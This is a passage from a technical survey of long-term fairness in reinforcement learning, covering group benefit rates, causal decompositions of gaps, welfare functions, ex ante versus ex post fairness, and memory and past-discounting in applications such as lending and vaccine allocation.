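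Adding up rates also makes some applicants count for more than others. In the table, one more acceptance in group B raises its total by ten percentage points in round one but by only one point in round two. A bank that wanted to improve its fairness score with as few extra acceptances as possible would favour people who apply in quiet periods, which Xu and colleagues call temporal discrimination. They find the same flaw in the criteria of Wen and colleagues and of Chi and colleagues. It does not affect results in Wen's loan model, because everyone there faces a decision in every round, and the two calculations agree when group sizes stay constant.

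The Long-term Benefit Rate gives the same result whether a bank turned people away because of their group or ran out of money in the month when most of that group applied. The bank in the blue and red example could therefore object that it treated everyone alike in each round, and that the red group happened to apply at a bad time.

### Training an agent to equalise the rates

To train an agent, Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty for bias from its usual reward. With two groups, the agent maximises

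J = η − α(z_A − z_B)²

where η is its discounted reward, z is each group's Long-term Benefit Rate, and α sets the weight on fairness. Common training methods estimate how a small change in the policy would affect a total that builds up step by step. A ratio of two totals doesn't build up this way, so these methods can't handle z directly. But its numerator S and denominator D are both ordinary totals, and the quotient rule from calculus combines their gradients:

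∇z = ∇S/D − S∇D/D²

The same rule works for the "advantage" of an action, which is how much more of a quantity the agent can expect from that action than from its policy's average in the same state. Writing Adv for the advantage, the agent learns from

Adv(fair) = Adv(reward) − 2α(z_A − z_B)(u_A − u_B)

where u = Adv(S)/D − S·Adv(D)/D² for each group. Any standard method can then use Adv(fair) in place of the usual advantage. Xu and colleagues chose proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update.

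In the example with rates of 83% and 17%, ignoring discounting, accepting one more qualified applicant from group B reduces the penalty by about 0.012α. The penalty also falls when D gets smaller. If one qualified applicant whom the bank would have refused stops applying, the penalty falls by about 0.002α, or 17% of the reduction from accepting one. An agent can therefore improve its fairness score by discouraging people it wasn't going to serve. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose an extra reward for maintaining the disadvantaged group's demand.

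With more than two groups, the penalty would depend only on the highest and lowest rates, and training could become unstable as different groups became the highest or lowest. Xu and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations that use every group's rate. With five groups and the setting they used, the approximation overstates the true bias by at most 0.16.

The experiments tested the method in three simulations. In the first, a bank lends to two groups. In the second, an agent vaccinates people in a social network, and a group's rate is its vaccinations divided by its new infections. In the third, an agent divides 30 units of attention among five sites to find incidents, and each site's rate is the share of its incidents that the agent finds. The comparison methods were PPO without a fairness term, a version of PPO that subtracts past bias from the reward, and a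 version that discourages bias from growing in the next step.

In lending, the new method reached a bias of 0.02, against about 0.16 for plain PPO and more than 0.08 for the other two methods. In the vaccination problem, it reached 0.01 with the same reward as plain PPO, while the method that subtracted past bias was equally fair but earned much less reward. In the attention problem, it had the lowest bias and the highest reward. However, Xu and colleagues had made the vaccination and attention problems harder, partly because the methods performed similarly on the original versions. In the original attention problem, plain PPO had a bias of only about 0.05.

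The gap closed differently in each problem. In lending, the disadvantaged group received more loans, and its number of qualified applicants fell slightly. In the vaccination problem, the agent moved vaccinations from the advantaged group to the disadvantaged one. In the attention problem, much of the improvement came from fewer incidents at the worst-served site and more at the best-served one. The additional incidents hardly benefit anyone, but they reduce the measured bias by lowering that site's discovery rate.

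Measuring demand is easier in a simulation than in a bank, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that a bank can't solve this by checking equality of opportunity only among accepted applicants. The gap between groups is then always zero, because everyone in the comparison got a loan.

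### Equal loans and unequal scores

Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024), in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most work of this kind equalises the wrong thing. They define long-term fairness as groups having the same distribution of states, meaning features such as credit scores, after a long time. Equal approval rates don't guarantee this. When the bank in the earlier lending example approved 60% of both groups, the gap in average scores grew to 87 points, compared with 81 when it lent for profit.

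This objection applies more to counting loans as the benefit than to the mathematics, since Wen and colleagues allow ρ to be something else, such as the change in a borrower's score. But equal states aren't enough either if the same score brings one group fewer jobs or less income.

### When the environment causes the gap

All of these criteria measure a gap between groups, whatever its cause. *MAFE* (2025), which introduces simulated environments for studying fairness among several agents, makes this criticism of earlier long-term methods, including that of Xu and colleagues. A lender may treat both groups identically and still be penalised for a gap that arises because employers or credit-scoring companies treat the groups differently.

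Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, trace the sources of a gap with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The state affects the action, and both affect the reward and the next state. Group membership can affect every part of the process:

| Arrow | Example in lending | Source of the inequality |
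|---|---|---|
| Group → current state | Group A starts with lower scores | The past |
| Group → action | The bank uses a higher cutoff for group A | The policy |
| Group → reward | The same loan at the same score brings group A less income | The environment |
| Group → next state | Repaying a loan raises scores in group A by less | The environment |

An environment has "dynamics fairness" if it has neither of the last two arrows. If the groups also start from the same state, any gap in their long-run returns must come from the policy.

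The test for dynamics fairness uses a counterfactual quantity called the natural direct effect. It measures how much better group A would do if the environment treated its members as members of group B, while their states and the agent's decisions stayed as they are. Nobody can observe this directly, but Deng and colleagues show how to estimate it from ordinary data. For the next state, S′, it equals

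Σ P(s, a | group A) × (E[S′ | group B, s, a] − E[S′ | group A, s, a])

summed over all states and actions. The formula for the reward is the same with R in place of S′. If either result differs from zero, the environment violates dynamics fairness.

Suppose the bank lends to 60% of group A, all with scores of 700, and 90% of borrowers in both groups repay. A default lowers a score by 150 points in either group, but repaying raises it by 75 points in group B and only 60 in group A. The expected gain from a loan is then 52.5 points in group B and 39 in group A, a difference of 13.5. People without loans keep their scores, so the natural direct effect is 0.6 × 13.5 = 8.1 points per round. Group A gains that much less than it would with group B's score changes, even though the bank treats both groups alike.

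Deng and colleagues tried the test in a simulation where an agent sends resources to two sites with problems such as rat infestations. They built 64 versions of the environment that varied the advantage in the reward, and 64 more that varied the advantage in the transitions. The estimates were close to zero when neither site had an advantage and moved further from zero as the advantage grew.

The method would be harder to apply to real data because it assumes that no hidden factor affects both the state and what follows from it. If scores leave out savings, and savings differ between groups, the test may suggest that the environment treats the groups differently when it actually responds to savings. The result can also be zero when the environment is unfair, because an advantage for one group at high scores can cancel a disadvantage at low ones.

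The size of the direct effect of group membership does not settle how much of a gap the environment caused. In one of Deng and colleagues' illustrative models, the reward is 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 depends on group, state and action with equal weight. With one choice of parameters, the disadvantaged group gets the reward 50% of the time and the advantaged group almost always. Changing only the disadvantaged group's membership would close about 45 percentage points of the 50-point gap. But if its states and actions already matched the advantaged group's, changing its membership would add only about 0.2 points, since its chance of the reward would already be close to 100%. The factors interact, so the share of the gap assigned to each depends on which one changes first.

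If the environment violates dynamics fairness and the aim is equal long-run well-being, the agent generally has to treat the groups differently. If the environment is fair, the agent should correct inherited differences and then treat the groups alike, because further special treatment could open a new gap. Deng and colleagues' algorithm, InsightFair, applies this principle. It learns a model of the environment, tests the model for dynamics fairness, and uses the same actions for both groups only if the model passes and the groups' states are nearly equal. It also penalises the predicted gap in returns.

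In an unfair version of the resource problem, InsightFair earned slightly less than the same planning method without fairness, but the gap between the groups was much smaller. A version that aimed for equal states also reduced the gap, partly by making the advantaged group worse off. In a lending simulation with unfair dynamics, a version that had to make identical decisions for both groups did worst.

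### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Deng and colleagues look for unfairness in the environment. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, start from the policy and work out how much of a gap it adds. They measure how much each person's qualifications, such as a credit score, improve over the whole run. A policy satisfies "qualification gain parity" if the average improvement is the same in both groups. They then divide any difference into three parts by comparing the real policy with two hypothetical ones:

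1. Under the first hypothetical policy, the bank refuses everyone. Any difference between the groups that remains is the "spurious" effect, which comes from the environment alone.
2. Under the second, people move through the same states as under the real policy, but each round's gain is what they would have had after a refusal in that round. Subtracting the results of the refuse-everyone policy gives the indirect effect, the part that comes from the policy having moved people into different states.
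3. Subtracting the second policy's results from the real ones gives the direct effect, which is what the decisions add to the gains in the rounds when the bank makes them.

Suppose everyone starts with a score of 580. In round one, the bank lends to everyone in group B and nobody in group A, and the loans raise group B's scores to 620. In round two, it lends to nobody. In a round without a loan, members of group B lose 10 points if their score is below 600 and none if it is higher. Members of group A lose 15 points in each round without a loan, because jobs are disappearing where they live.

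| | Group B | Group A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Indirect effect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Change if the bank refused everyone | −20 | −30 | 10 |
| Total change in score | 40 | −30 | 70 |

The direct effect on group B is 50 because its members gained 40 points in round one instead of losing 10. The indirect effect is 10 because the loan put them above 600, where they no longer lost points in round two. The remaining 10 points of the difference would exist even if the bank had never lent to anyone.

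The labels "direct" and "spurious" can mislead. If a first loan raises a borrower's score enough for the bank to approve her again, the gain from the second loan counts as direct, although it is also a delayed result of the first. The baseline of refusing everyone isn't neutral, because refusals harm people in the loan model of Wen and colleagues. If refusals hurt group A more than group B, the spurious effect includes that difference, even though the bank caused it.

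The direct effect is related to benefit fairness, a rule for single decisions that requires the same chance of approval for people in different groups who would benefit equally from a loan. If both groups pass through states with the same potential benefits, following this rule removes the direct effect. Otherwise, the bank can't both follow the rule and remove the direct effect. A group whose members have less to gain from each loan will gain less under equal treatment, so closing the gap requires giving its members a better chance of approval than people in the other group who would benefit equally.

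Lear and Zhang trained lending agents in three simulated settings. In two, the groups started with different scores, and in the third they started equal but their scores drifted differently without loans. The agents produced smaller differences between groups in qualification gain than three comparison methods did. Their profit was fairly competitive without a benefit fairness term, but adding the term usually reduced it. The direct effect changed more during training than the indirect effect, and Lear and Zhang infer that a policy's immediate effects are easier to correct than its delayed ones.

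Lear and Zhang's results depend heavily on how they define a gain. They measure it as the change in the cube of the credit level, reasoning that progress is harder at the top. Moving from level 7 to level 8 therefore counts about 24 times as much as moving from level 1 to level 2, so a group concentrated at the bottom would need many more improvements to match a few at the top. Equal gains also preserve any initial gap, so they offer an extension that adds the starting difference to the total. With this extension, the groups' final score distributions were closer together than under the comparison methods.

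### Who should close the gap

A bank could use this decomposition to argue that it should repair only the direct and indirect effects, which account for 60 of the 70 points in the example. But Lear and Zhang's training penalty applies to the whole difference, so their agent also has to make up for the disappearing jobs. Wen and Xu's criteria cover every cause of a gap too. Deng and colleagues describe their result as a mathematical justification for compensating a disadvantaged group, but it justifies compensation only if we already accept equal well-being as the goal.

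Wen and colleagues show that the same methods can also work under the opposite view, that a bank isn't responsible for correcting for past discrimination. They define fairness so that the bank may not discriminate by race but may use income, even if past discrimination lowered it. Adopting this definition changes only which starting states the constraint in the linear programme compares.

Even if the bank accepts responsibility, it can act only through its loans. In the example where repaying adds fewer points in group A, the most direct remedy would be changing the scoring formula, which the bank doesn't control. Lending more to group A would help only people whose scores a loan would raise on average. Even under the more generous formula, a loan lowers the score of someone at 550 by an average of 15 points. Once the bank has lent to everyone in group A who would benefit, it can meet a stricter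 limit on the gap only by refusing good borrowers in group B.

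## Fairness as the welfare of everyone affected over time

Refusing good borrowers in group B narrows the gap between the groups, but it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. This counts as an improvement under a criterion that measures only the gap, and as a loss under a welfare criterion, which depends on everyone's return, meaning the discounted total of what each person or group receives.

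The simplest way to combine returns is to add them up, perhaps with weights. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can go wrong for a logistics company that trains an agent to complete as many deliveries as possible. Total deliveries rise, but service to some places gets much worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, the agent starts to neglect others instead. Fixed weights can't make the agent favour whoever has received less. Suppose a delivery in the hills takes twice as long as one in town. The agent never goes to the hills if a delivery there earns 1.9 times as much, and never goes to town if it earns 2.1 times as much.

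### Welfare functions

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use a welfare function W that meets the three requirements introduced earlier. For a list of returns v, one per person, impartiality means that (10, 2) and (2, 10) get the same score, and efficiency means that W(v) goes up if somebody's return rises and nobody's falls. Equity is also known as the transfer principle, or Pigou–Dalton principle. In symbols, moving an amount ε from person i to person j raises W, as long as

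0 < ε < vᵢ − vⱼ

Moving 3 units turns (10, 2) into (7, 5), which must score higher. Moving 8 would only swap the two people's positions.

These requirements don't determine whether (6, 5) is better than (10, 2). It is more equal, but the total is one unit lower. Welfare functions differ in how much of the total they give up for equality. Three are common in this literature:

- Maximin welfare is the lowest return, min(v₁, …, vₙ).
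- Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ)^(1/n).
- The generalized Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so that the worst-off person's return always has the largest weight.

In their experiments, Siddique and colleagues halved the weight at each successive place in the order, which for two people gives weights of 1 and 0.5. The generalized Gini score of (10, 2) is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and the score of (6, 5) is 1 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

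| Returns | Sum | Maximin | Nash | Generalized Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 12 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 6 and 5 | 11 | 5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 20 and 1 | 21 | 1 | 4.5 | 11 |

All three functions score (6, 5) above (10, 2), but the Gini function scores (20, 1) highest. With these weights, an extra unit for the better-off person counts half as much as one for the worse-off person, however large the gap already is. Under Nash welfare, an extra unit counts for less the more someone has. Doubling one return and halving the other leaves the Nash score unchanged, so (10, 2) and (20, 1) tie.

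Maximin gives (5, 5) and (5, 9) the same score, so it doesn't fully satisfy efficiency. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest returns. The Gini function approaches maximin as all the weights except the largest shrink towards zero, and approaches an ordinary average as the weights become equal.

Nash welfare is zero if anyone has nothing, however well the others do, and it doesn't work with negative returns. But the policy that maximises it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's return. Fan and colleagues trained agents to gather gold, gems and swords, treating each resource as a person. When they raised the value of a sword to 50, an agent that maximised a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while one that maximised Nash welfare gathered roughly the same mix as before. This is useful when nobody knows how to compare one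 person's loan with another person's job. However, it means that a person who gets only half as much benefit from everything receives no extra help.

Siddique and colleagues tested the Gini function on traffic lights at a simulated intersection of four roads. Agents trained on it produced slightly longer average waits than agents trained to minimise the average, but the waits were more equal between roads.

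None of these functions includes merit. A lender that maximised welfare might approve a worse-off applicant ahead of one who would earn the bank more. Jabbari and colleagues' rule forbids this if Q-values measure the bank's profit. Impartiality also excludes the reasons for a person's low return, so bad luck, past discrimination and the person's own choices all count the same.

### Fair chances or fair results

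Returns depend partly on chance, so a designer has to decide whether to average them before or after applying the welfare function. If G is the list of returns from one run of the policy, the two options are

W(E[G]) and E[W(G)]

A designer can measure either the welfare of expected returns or expected welfare. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether two people receive (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the Gini score gives full weight to the lower return and half weight to the higher one. Each person's expected return is 5, so the Gini score of the expected returns is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. But each actual result has a Gini score of 0 + 5 = 5, so the expected welfare is 5. A policy that always gives both people 4 scores 6 on either measure. The coin toss therefore scores higher than this policy on the welfare of expected returns but lower on expected welfare.

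For any concave welfare function, such as Nash or Gini, expected welfare is at most the welfare of expected returns. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) calls the first approach "ex post" fairness and the second "ex ante" fairness.

Siddique and colleagues average returns first, which measures whether people have fair chances. The best argument for this is that expected welfare is the same under a fair lottery as under favouritism. If the agent always gave the 10 units to the same person, expected welfare would still be 5, as with the coin toss, but the welfare of expected returns would fall from 7.5 to 5. When a good can't be divided, such as a single job or a dose of vaccine, a lottery may be the fairest option.

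Fan and colleagues calculate welfare for each run and then average it, so that a policy doesn't count as fair when it is unfair in every run and only balances out across runs. With Nash welfare, the coin toss scores 5 if returns are averaged first, but every actual result scores 0 because the person who loses the toss gets nothing, whatever their expected return.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends averaging returns first if people benefit from many runs of the policy, and averaging welfare if they benefit from only one. The choice therefore depends partly on what counts as one run. Suppose the same two people face 100 coin tosses, and the designer treats all of them as one run. On average, the luckier person ends up with about 540 and the other with about 460, so expected welfare is about 730, close to the 750 that comes from averaging returns first. The two measures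 give similar results because luck has mostly evened out. They still differ for mortgages or transplants, which most people seek only once or twice.

Researchers sometimes confuse expected welfare with the welfare of expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts policies after training, rejects expected welfare on the grounds that it can't ensure fairness when the welfare function is non-linear. But the theorem that justifies the paper's method shows that the method maximises expected welfare. The two measures are equal when returns don't vary between runs, but not in general. The 2020 paper acknowledges a similar mismatch. Its version of deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, optimises expected welfare, although the paper's stated aim is to optimise the welfare of expected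 returns. Good results from such methods therefore don't show that it is better to average returns before calculating welfare.

The choice also affects how hard it is to compute the best policy. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare in every environment, even when nothing is random. Their proof uses an agent that goes through a list of items and gives each one to somebody. Finding its best policy means finding the best way to divide indivisible goods, which is already known to be hard. The best policy for the Nash welfare of expected returns is much easier to compute, since the agent can in effect divide an item by giving each person a chance of getting it.

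Dütting and colleagues find a large difference between ex ante and ex post welfare when an agent must divide a fixed budget among people who arrive one at a time. The agent sees how much each person would benefit only when that person arrives, and can't change its decision later. They compare the agent with a "prophet" who knows everything in advance. Their welfare functions have a parameter α, which gives the ordinary average at 0, Nash welfare at 1 and maximin as it goes to infinity. If the agent is given the probability of each level of benefit, it can always achieve at least half of the prophet's ex ante welfare, for any α. For ex post welfare with α above 1, the guarantee falls to 1/n, where n is the number of people. With 100 people, that is 1% instead of 50%, which the agent could also guarantee by splitting the budget equally.

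A learning agent usually doesn't know these probabilities in advance. Dütting and colleagues show that if it has only a finite number of samples, the ex ante guarantee for α above 1 also falls to 1/n. Fair chances are therefore easier to provide mainly when the agent already knows its environment well.

A designer could require both kinds of fairness. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes "best-of-both-worlds" methods for dividing goods, which choose a lottery that is exactly fair in expectation and approximately fair in every possible result. With one indivisible item, approximate fairness has to allow somebody to get nothing, so these methods don't help the person who loses the toss.

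### Why the past matters

An agent can add the ordinary reward it earns now to what it expects later, but it can't add welfare scores this way. Suppose two people get (10, 0) in round one and (0, 10) in round two. Each round has a Gini score of 5, but the total of (10, 10) has a score of 15. An agent that scored the rounds separately and added the scores would choose to give both people 4 in each round, which scores 6 + 6 = 12 instead of 5 + 5 = 10, even though taking turns would leave each person with 10 instead of 8.

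*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends scoring each step separately when an imbalance at a single moment matters in itself, for example because it is dangerous. This would make sense for dividing oxygen among patients, who all need it continuously.

When fairness depends on total rewards, the agent needs to consider what people have already received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two people have received 10 and 0 so far, and the agent can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the better-off person, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favors (5, 5). But the totals would be (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is better over the whole run.

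The agent in this example may not need a memory. If the first person always gets 10 at the start, a planner can allow for that in advance. Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that some policy without memory always maximizes the welfare of expected returns, provided it can choose actions at random. This isn't true for expected welfare.

Fan and colleagues prove that an agent without memory can achieve much lower expected Nash welfare than one with memory. In a ten-person version of their example, one person chosen at random receives a unit. The agent must then give nine more units to nine different people. It should leave out the person who already has a unit, but if the current state doesn't record who that is, an agent without memory can only guess. It guesses right one time in ten. Otherwise, one person ends up with two units and another with none, so Nash welfare is zero. Its expected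 Nash welfare is therefore 0.1, while an agent with memory gets 1 every time. But if the agent without memory guesses at random, everyone's expected return is one unit. The Nash welfare of expected returns is then 1 with or without memory, so someone who cares only about fair chances has no reason to give this agent a memory.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of each person's rewards and a separate estimate of what each person will receive after every action. It then picks the action with the highest welfare for the two combined:

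W(rewards so far + expected future rewards)

In a simulated taxi problem where each route counted as a person, this agent achieved higher Nash welfare than the same agent without the running total. A weighted sum gave the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi favoured the shortest routes. The learning process has been proven to converge, but not necessarily to the best policy. It took longer to converge with more routes.

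### When to check for fairness

Running totals show who has received how much, but not when. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in country B wait two months for their first dose.

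Alamdari and colleagues call fairness "non-Markovian" when it depends on this kind of history and not only on the current state. They measure it with a status function, which turns the history so far into a number for each person, such as doses received. An aggregation function then turns those numbers into a fairness score. It could be a welfare function or simply the gap between countries with a minus sign. They distinguish four kinds of fairness by when the check takes place. The table applies them to the first vaccine plan and adds up the gaps found at each check:

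| Kind of fairness | Time of check | Total gap in doses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | 0 |
| Periodic | Every two months | 40,000 |
| Anytime | Every month, the shortest step here | 80,000 |
| Bounded | When a condition holds, such as 60,000 doses delivered | 20,000 |

The second plan has no gap at any of these checks. A planner who faces a check only every four months can choose the first plan, which may be cheaper, without getting a lower fairness score.

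Adding up the gaps has the drawback of ignoring which country was behind. Suppose another 80,000 doses follow, and this time country B gets its doses first. The monthly gaps over both batches add up to 160,000, although the countries have taken turns. Alamdari and colleagues suggest also adding up how far each country is above or below the average. Country B is behind by a total of 40,000 dose-months in the first batch and ahead by the same amount in the second, so the two cancel. Whether they should cancel depends on what is being distributed. Early doses in the second batch don't help people who fell ill while waiting for the first.

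COVAX, the international programme for distributing Covid vaccines, faced the same problem. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm accounted for how many doses each country had already received from the programme.

### Memory as part of the state

Alamdari and colleagues' main example is a shop that gives out 24 doughnuts, which three children should share equally. The children eat their doughnuts immediately, so nothing in the shop shows who has had one. The shop can look the same whether a child has had eight doughnuts or none, so an ordinary policy, which depends only on the current state, would have to treat the two situations alike.

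The solution is to add a memory to the state, here a count of each child's doughnuts, along with a rule for updating it. The agent can then calculate the fairness score from the current state. If the designer adds up the scores over time, the agent can use them as an ordinary reward and learn with standard methods. For periodic fairness, the memory also needs a counter that shows when the next check is due. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by its average score over possible runs, so they agree with Fan in the averaging dispute.

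A larger memory makes learning slower, because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of counts. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories), reduces this problem by reusing each experience. Suppose the agent gives a doughnut to the second child, and the counts change from (3, 2, 4) to (3, 3, 4). The agent can calculate that the same action would have changed (4, 2, 4) to (4, 3, 4), and what the fairness score would have been. It learns from both cases without giving out a second doughnut. This works because the counts don't affect who comes into the shop. If children who kept missing out stopped coming, the agent would learn the wrong lesson from the hypothetical cases.

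In the main experiment, a shop baked one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers was at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut went to waste if the agent chose somebody who wasn't there. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare than agents that stored the same counts but learned only from real experiences. It also did better than an agent with a recurrent neural network, which has to learn what to remember. But FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the agents that stored the same counts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the imagined experiences.

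In a second experiment, a bank lent to four people in two groups for 40 steps. The fairness score was the negative of the difference in the number of loans between the groups, and the bank also had to make a profit of at least 10%. All the agents learned to reach the profit target, and FairQCM had the best fairness score. With two people per group, the experiment tests whether an agent can learn to keep count, but it is weak evidence about real lending.

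Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can replace the history only if the status function has a finite number of possible values and a finite-state machine can calculate it. A running total that can grow forever doesn't qualify. They add that in practice a policy may not run long enough for this theoretical limit to matter.

### A memory that fades

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that tracking each person's undiscounted total makes fairness harder to learn over long horizons. If a person can receive up to 1 unit per round, their total after 10,000 rounds can be anywhere between 0 and 10,000. Recorded to the nearest 0.1, that total has about 100,000 possible values. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people, so the agent keeps entering states it has never seen before.

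Kumar and Yeoh therefore discount the past in the same way that reinforcement learning discounts the future. In each round, the agent multiplies its memory of what a person has received by a factor γₚ between 0 and 1, then adds what the person has just received:

new memory = γₚ × old memory + latest benefit

With a factor of 0.9, somebody who receives 1 unit in every round has a memory value of 1, then 1.9, then 2.71 and so on. It never exceeds 10, because the maximum is

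u_max/(1 − γₚ) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

where u_max is the most that anyone can receive in a round. A factor of 0 removes all memory of earlier rounds, and a factor of 1 restores the full total. With 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in about 6.6 rounds, and with 0.99 in about 69.

Even a bounded memory can have more possible states than any agent could visit. With ten people and a factor of 0.9, recording values to the nearest 0.1 leaves about 10²⁰ combinations, compared with 10⁵⁰ for full totals after 10,000 rounds. The more important advantage of the bound is that the range doesn't grow, so what the agent learns in early rounds stays relevant later.

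Storing averages instead of totals would also keep the values within a fixed range. But to update an average correctly, the agent needs to know how many rounds have passed, and that number grows without limit. New decisions also change the average less and less, so the agent gets hardly any feedback on fairness late in a long run.

Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea with ten simulated people and two units to give out in each round. Two of the people always gained between 0.8 and 1 from a unit, while the others' gain varied between 0 and 1. An agent that maximized only the total benefit would nearly always choose those two. The reward gave 90% of the weight to improving maximin or Nash welfare and 10% to the total benefit. Kumar and Yeoh trained each agent for a million steps, with runs of between 100 and 10,000 rounds, and repeated each test ten times.

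In runs of up to 500 rounds, the agent that kept full totals learned to be fair. With 10,000 rounds, it was no fairer than an agent with no memory, while agents with a suitable discounted memory still kept inequality low. The best discount factor depended on the welfare function. A factor of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but maximin needed 0.99 because its score changes only when the worst-off person's position does.

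Kumar and Yeoh measured inequality using everyone's full, undiscounted totals, so the agents with fading memories did better even by the standard of an agent that remembers everything. This supports discounting as an aid to learning, whether or not people should forget the past, but it doesn't show that full totals make learning impossible. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge in an appendix that some of the unsuccessful agents seemed to be catching up near the end of training and might succeed with much more time.

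Their proof also doesn't rule out every exact memory. An agent that maximises maximin or Gini welfare needs only the differences between people's totals, because adding the same amount to everyone's total doesn't change which action is best. Alamdari and colleagues had already tried such a memory, which subtracts the lowest total from all the others, and FairQCM used it in the lending experiment. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test it. A fair policy keeps the differences small even after 10,000 rounds, but they can grow large while the agent is still learning and treats people unequally. This memory therefore has no guaranteed limit, but it keeps all the relevant information.

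### What discounting forgives

Kumar and Yeoh also defend discounting as fairer in some cases. In their example, Alice is the only person in the system for ten rounds, and then Bob joins. Suppose the agent gives out one unit per round and maximises maximin welfare. If it uses full totals, Bob gets every unit for the next ten rounds, until he has as much as Alice. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob by being there first. With a discount factor of 0.9, Alice's discounted total is about 6.5 when Bob arrives. Bob gets the next five units, and then they take turns, so Alice stays about five units ahead permanently.

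Now suppose that Bob was there from the start, and the agent refused him ten times because of his group. The memory values are the same, so discounting reduces what Bob is owed just as it reduces a harmless head start, and he gets five units in compensation for the ten he missed.

It also limits how much compensation anyone can receive. If the agent gives everything to Alice for 30 rounds, her memory value is about 9.6. After 100 rounds, it is almost 10. In both cases, Bob gets seven units in a row before they start taking turns, although he missed 30 units in one case and 100 in the other. Once a person has been excluded for about 30 rounds, further exclusion adds almost nothing to the compensation they later receive.

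How quickly past decisions lose weight depends on both the factor and the length of a round. If a bank makes decisions monthly, a factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of a wrongful refusal to about 0.2% of its original value after five years, while a factor of 0.99 reduces it to 55%. The experiments can show which factor helps an agent learn, but not how long a bank should be answerable for a refusal.

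Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research showing that people care less about distant events and become more willing to forgive as time passes. This is evidence about how people judge fairness, and a system that ignored it might seem vindictive. But the person who was wronged usually decides whether to forgive. With a discount factor, the institution that did the wrong automatically gives it less weight over time, even if the victim has not forgiven it.

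The effects of a decision can also last much longer than the agent's memory of it. A loan that paid for training may raise someone's income for decades, but if its value in memory is multiplied by 0.9 each month, that value halves in about seven months. Once the loan has faded from memory, the agent would treat the borrower and someone it had refused as equals, even though the gap between them might still be growing. A status function based on people's current income would avoid this because current income would reflect the loan's lasting effects.

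A more direct solution to the latecomer problem than forgetting is to divide what each person received by what they could have received while they were present, as Xu and colleagues do with their Long-term Benefit Rate. If Bob has just arrived after ten rounds, he missed nothing in those rounds, and the agent has nothing to make up for. If he was there and the agent refused him all ten times, his rate is zero and the agent has more to make up for. This separates the two cases without discounting either, but it requires an accurate record of who was eligible, including people who stopped applying because they expected a refusal.

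## Whether rules that are fair today help or harm people later

Demographic parity and equality of opportunity usually make a bank approve more people from the group it would otherwise refuse most often. Someone who cares about long-run group outcomes or welfare, rather than judging fairness by the decisions themselves, has to ask how the extra loans affect the people who get them. This is the first point on which these views lead to conflicting recommendations.

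Liu and colleagues worked out the answer for one round of lending. With their score changes of +75 and −150, a loan helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds, while a bank that earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default needs a chance above 80%. These two thresholds create three zones:

| Chance of repayment | Example | Bank's average profit | Average change in score |
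|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | Score of 700, 90% repay | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| Between 67% and 80% | Score of 625, 75% repay | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| Below 67% | Score of 500, 50% repay | −1.5 | −37.5 |

A fairness rule helps if it extends lending into the middle zone and harms if it pushes lending far into the bottom one.

### The outcome curve

Suppose group A has 100 applicants, 20 with a score of 700, 20 with 625 and 60 with 500. The bank approves people from the highest score down. The group's average score then changes with its approval rate, a relationship that Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve:

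| Approval rate in group A | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 50% | +10.5 |
| 78% | 0 |
| 100% | −8.25 |

Between 20% and 50%, the group's average rises more than it would under a bank that seeks only profit. Between 50% and 78%, the average still rises, but by less than it would without a fairness rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above 78%, the average falls below its starting point, which they call active harm.

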